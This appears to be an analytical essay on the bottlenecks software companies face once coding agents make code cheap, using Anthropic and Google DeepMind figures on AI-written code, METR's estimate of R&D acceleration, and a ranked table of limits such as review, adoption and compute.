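Software companies that use agents depend on someone else's chips, and model sellers limit how many tokens a customer can send per minute. A company that hits its limit has to wait, however much it is willing to pay. On OpenRouter, a typical agent conversation processed about 9.7 million tokens in around 16 minutes, or 0.6 million a minute. At that rate, 15 engineers each running three agents at once would need about 27 million tokens a minute. More than nine tenths of an agent's input comes from the cache, so the company would need only about 2.5 million a minute if the seller didn't count cached text toward the limit.

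For most companies, this is a nuisance they can solve by buying a higher limit or using a second seller. Cursor faced a much more serious problem when OpenAI threatened to cut it off. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard warns that a company that commits to one AI provider too early may find itself stuck with the wrong one within a year. A company can limit that risk by keeping its own tests of model quality, so it can switch without guessing how well another model will work.

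More competition between sellers helps more than better models do. SpaceX's AI business is a distant third on Ramp, but its share rose 2.2 percentage points in October to 6.3% of businesses. Kharazian expects a three-way race with OpenAI and Anthropic.

For the model makers themselves, computing is a basic limit. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need even more than it has already committed to buy.

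### The model makers as a test

Anthropic and Google DeepMind adopted coding agents early and have more computing power than almost any software company, so they are a good place to see what happens when code is nearly free. These are Anthropic's figures, along with an outside estimate in the last row:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Code contributions written by Claude, September 2026 | over 90% |
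| Code per engineer per day, third quarter of 2026, compared with 2024 | over 45 times |
| AI research and development work led by Claude, August 2026 | 26% |
| Work that Claude did with no human involvement, August 2026 | none |
| Pace of model improvement, compared with earlier | about 2 times |

The code figures come from Anthropic's amended filing, as reported in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) incorrectly describes the 45-fold rise as a rise in productivity. Agents tend to write longer code than people do, and they also write tests, rewrite their own work and build single-use tools.

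If people wrote all of the code in 2024 and write 10% of it now, when there is 45 times as much, they would be writing 4.5 times as much by hand as before, which would be odd. For them to write no more than in 2024, their share would have to be about 2%. So either Claude's share is much closer to 98% than to 90%, or the count credits people with a lot of code that they didn't type.

The count also depends on what a company includes. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (October 2025) estimated that AI wrote about half of the code Anthropic merged, but perhaps 90% if the count included scripts that people ran once and threw away. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. The two baselines differ, but a jump from 8 to 45 within a quarter is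 far too big to reflect a similar jump in useful work.

Code volume is still somewhat informative. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the eightfold increase implies that coding agents more than doubled what each researcher gets done. This argument counts against a strict bottleneck. By Amdahl's law, researchers who spent half their time coding could at most double their research if coding became instant. Their code would then also only double, as a comment on Kwa's note points out. Since it rose eightfold, researchers must be using at least four times as much code for each hour of other work.

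People may be writing more code because it replaces some of their other work, as when a researcher runs ten experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. In that case, the extra code is valuable and output per person has risen a lot. But the extra code could also be padding. Kwa assumes that each line is as good and concise as before, and some colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion. In the METR survey, people worked 3 times as fast but produced at most twice the value, which suggests that the assumption is too generous.

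Anthropic's 26% is a better guide to how much people still do. IT之家 reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, sorted them into 378 detailed types, and had Claude research how staff did each one. A separate copy of Claude then graded each type on a scale from no AI to full autonomy. When Claude "leads" a task, it does most of the work from a general instruction and a person supervises. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work. Claude graded Claude's work, which could bias the result in either direction, and Anthropic chose the method.

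If all the tasks used to take equally long and the 26% now took no human time, output would rise by a factor of 1.35 (1 ÷ 0.74). To double output, people would also have to do the other 74% about 1.5 times as fast.

Human involvement looks more like a bottleneck at Google DeepMind. The company said in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It reported no significant speed-up in its progress. If the other 12% of changes took no time and the rest took as long as before, output would rise by only 14%. But people can steer a change much faster than they can write it, so the 88% figure doesn't mean they still do 88% of the old work.

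### Is Anthropic getting faster overall?

METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing unpublished test results and staffing data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Faster growth in training compute could not explain the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the choice of benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. AP (2026) describes the finding as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as fast as a year ago, but much of the evidence covers only well-defined tasks with clear answers.

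METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from speeding up further over the next year. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026), including the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Anthropic had said in August that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2, but METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

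A twofold gain is large but far below 45-fold. Estimates differ on how much progress speeds up when staff work faster. Earlier in 2026, when Anthropic's employees reported being about 4 times as productive, the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the requirement at about 5-fold. If each doubling of staff speed has the same effect, it speeds up progress by 14% on Anthropic's estimate and 35% on Redwood's. Both estimates imply that something other than staff time limits research, and the most likely limit is computing power for experiments.

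The human share is falling quickly, whatever its exact size. Claude led about 1% of the research and development work in early spring and 26% in August. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation rests on a few months of data from one company, and the last tasks to be automated may be much harder than the first.

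Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, even as Claude took over most of the coding. The company still gives a take-home test to applicants for performance engineering jobs, which involve making programs run faster, but it has had to redesign the test because Claude kept beating it. Anthropic evidently wants people who can do something Claude can't, and finds this increasingly hard to test for. Its hiring also reflects extraordinary revenue growth, so an ordinary software company with cheap code and flat sales has no reason to expand its staff in the same way.

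### Which limits have the best evidence?

This ranking is by how well the evidence supports each limit, which is not the same as how much it costs a typical company.

| Limit | Main evidence | Would better models ease it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reviewing and testing | Commits and releases of over 100,000 developers, and agreement among engineering leaders | Yes, and they have started to |
| 2. Customers' speed of adoption, including integration | Ramp's payment records and a survey of 150 buyers | Integration yes, approvals and budgets hardly |
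| 3. Deciding what to build | A randomised experiment on a related question, and self-reported speed and value | Partly |
| 4. Finding customers and earning trust | Buyers' accounts of how they choose | Little, since rivals have the same models |
| 5. Computing and suppliers | Strong for model makers, a few cases elsewhere | No, but competition and efficiency would |
| 6. Security and maintenance | Small surveys and time-use figures | Probably |
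| 7. Coordination and responsibility | Reports from Anthropic and a small survey | Coordination yes, responsibility no |
| 8. Access to data | Isolated cases | Only for messy data, not for permission |

Review comes first partly because it is easy to study. GitHub records every commit and release, but nobody keeps a similar record of the good product ideas a company never had. The GitHub data also doesn't separate review from the other steps between writing code and releasing it.

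### Are skilled engineers still the real constraint?

Several rows of that table describe work that only experienced engineers can do well: reviewing code, writing clear specifications, fixing incidents and keeping old systems running. On this view, engineers are still the bottleneck, but cheap code has shifted their work from typing to judgment and made good engineers scarcer.

In the earlier example, an engineer needed 8 hours to do a task by hand and 2 hours to review an agent's version. The company used to lose one task when an engineer was absent for a day, and now it loses four. Companies should therefore compete harder for people whose judgment they can rely on. Agents also take up a lot of those people's time, since Anthropic says the average user of Claude Code spends 20 hours a week with it.

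The supply of reviewers may shrink as well. AI startups employ about a third fewer entry-level staff than their peers, and junior engineers who ask Claude instead of a colleague may learn less about why a system works as it does. Reviewers are people who once wrote a lot of code, so if companies hire few juniors now, they could be short of experienced engineers in five or ten years, unless models can review their own work by then.

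There is good reason to doubt that the shortage will last that long, because models are improving at the tasks said to require people. In five months, Claude went from choosing research steps about as well as researchers to choosing them better. A test that experienced engineers can pass and models can't may need rewriting within a few months.

The argument also fits some companies much better than others. Another senior engineer raises revenue when customers are waiting for features whose code is stuck in review. But if a customer's security team has had the product for six months, hiring another engineer only gives that team more to approve.
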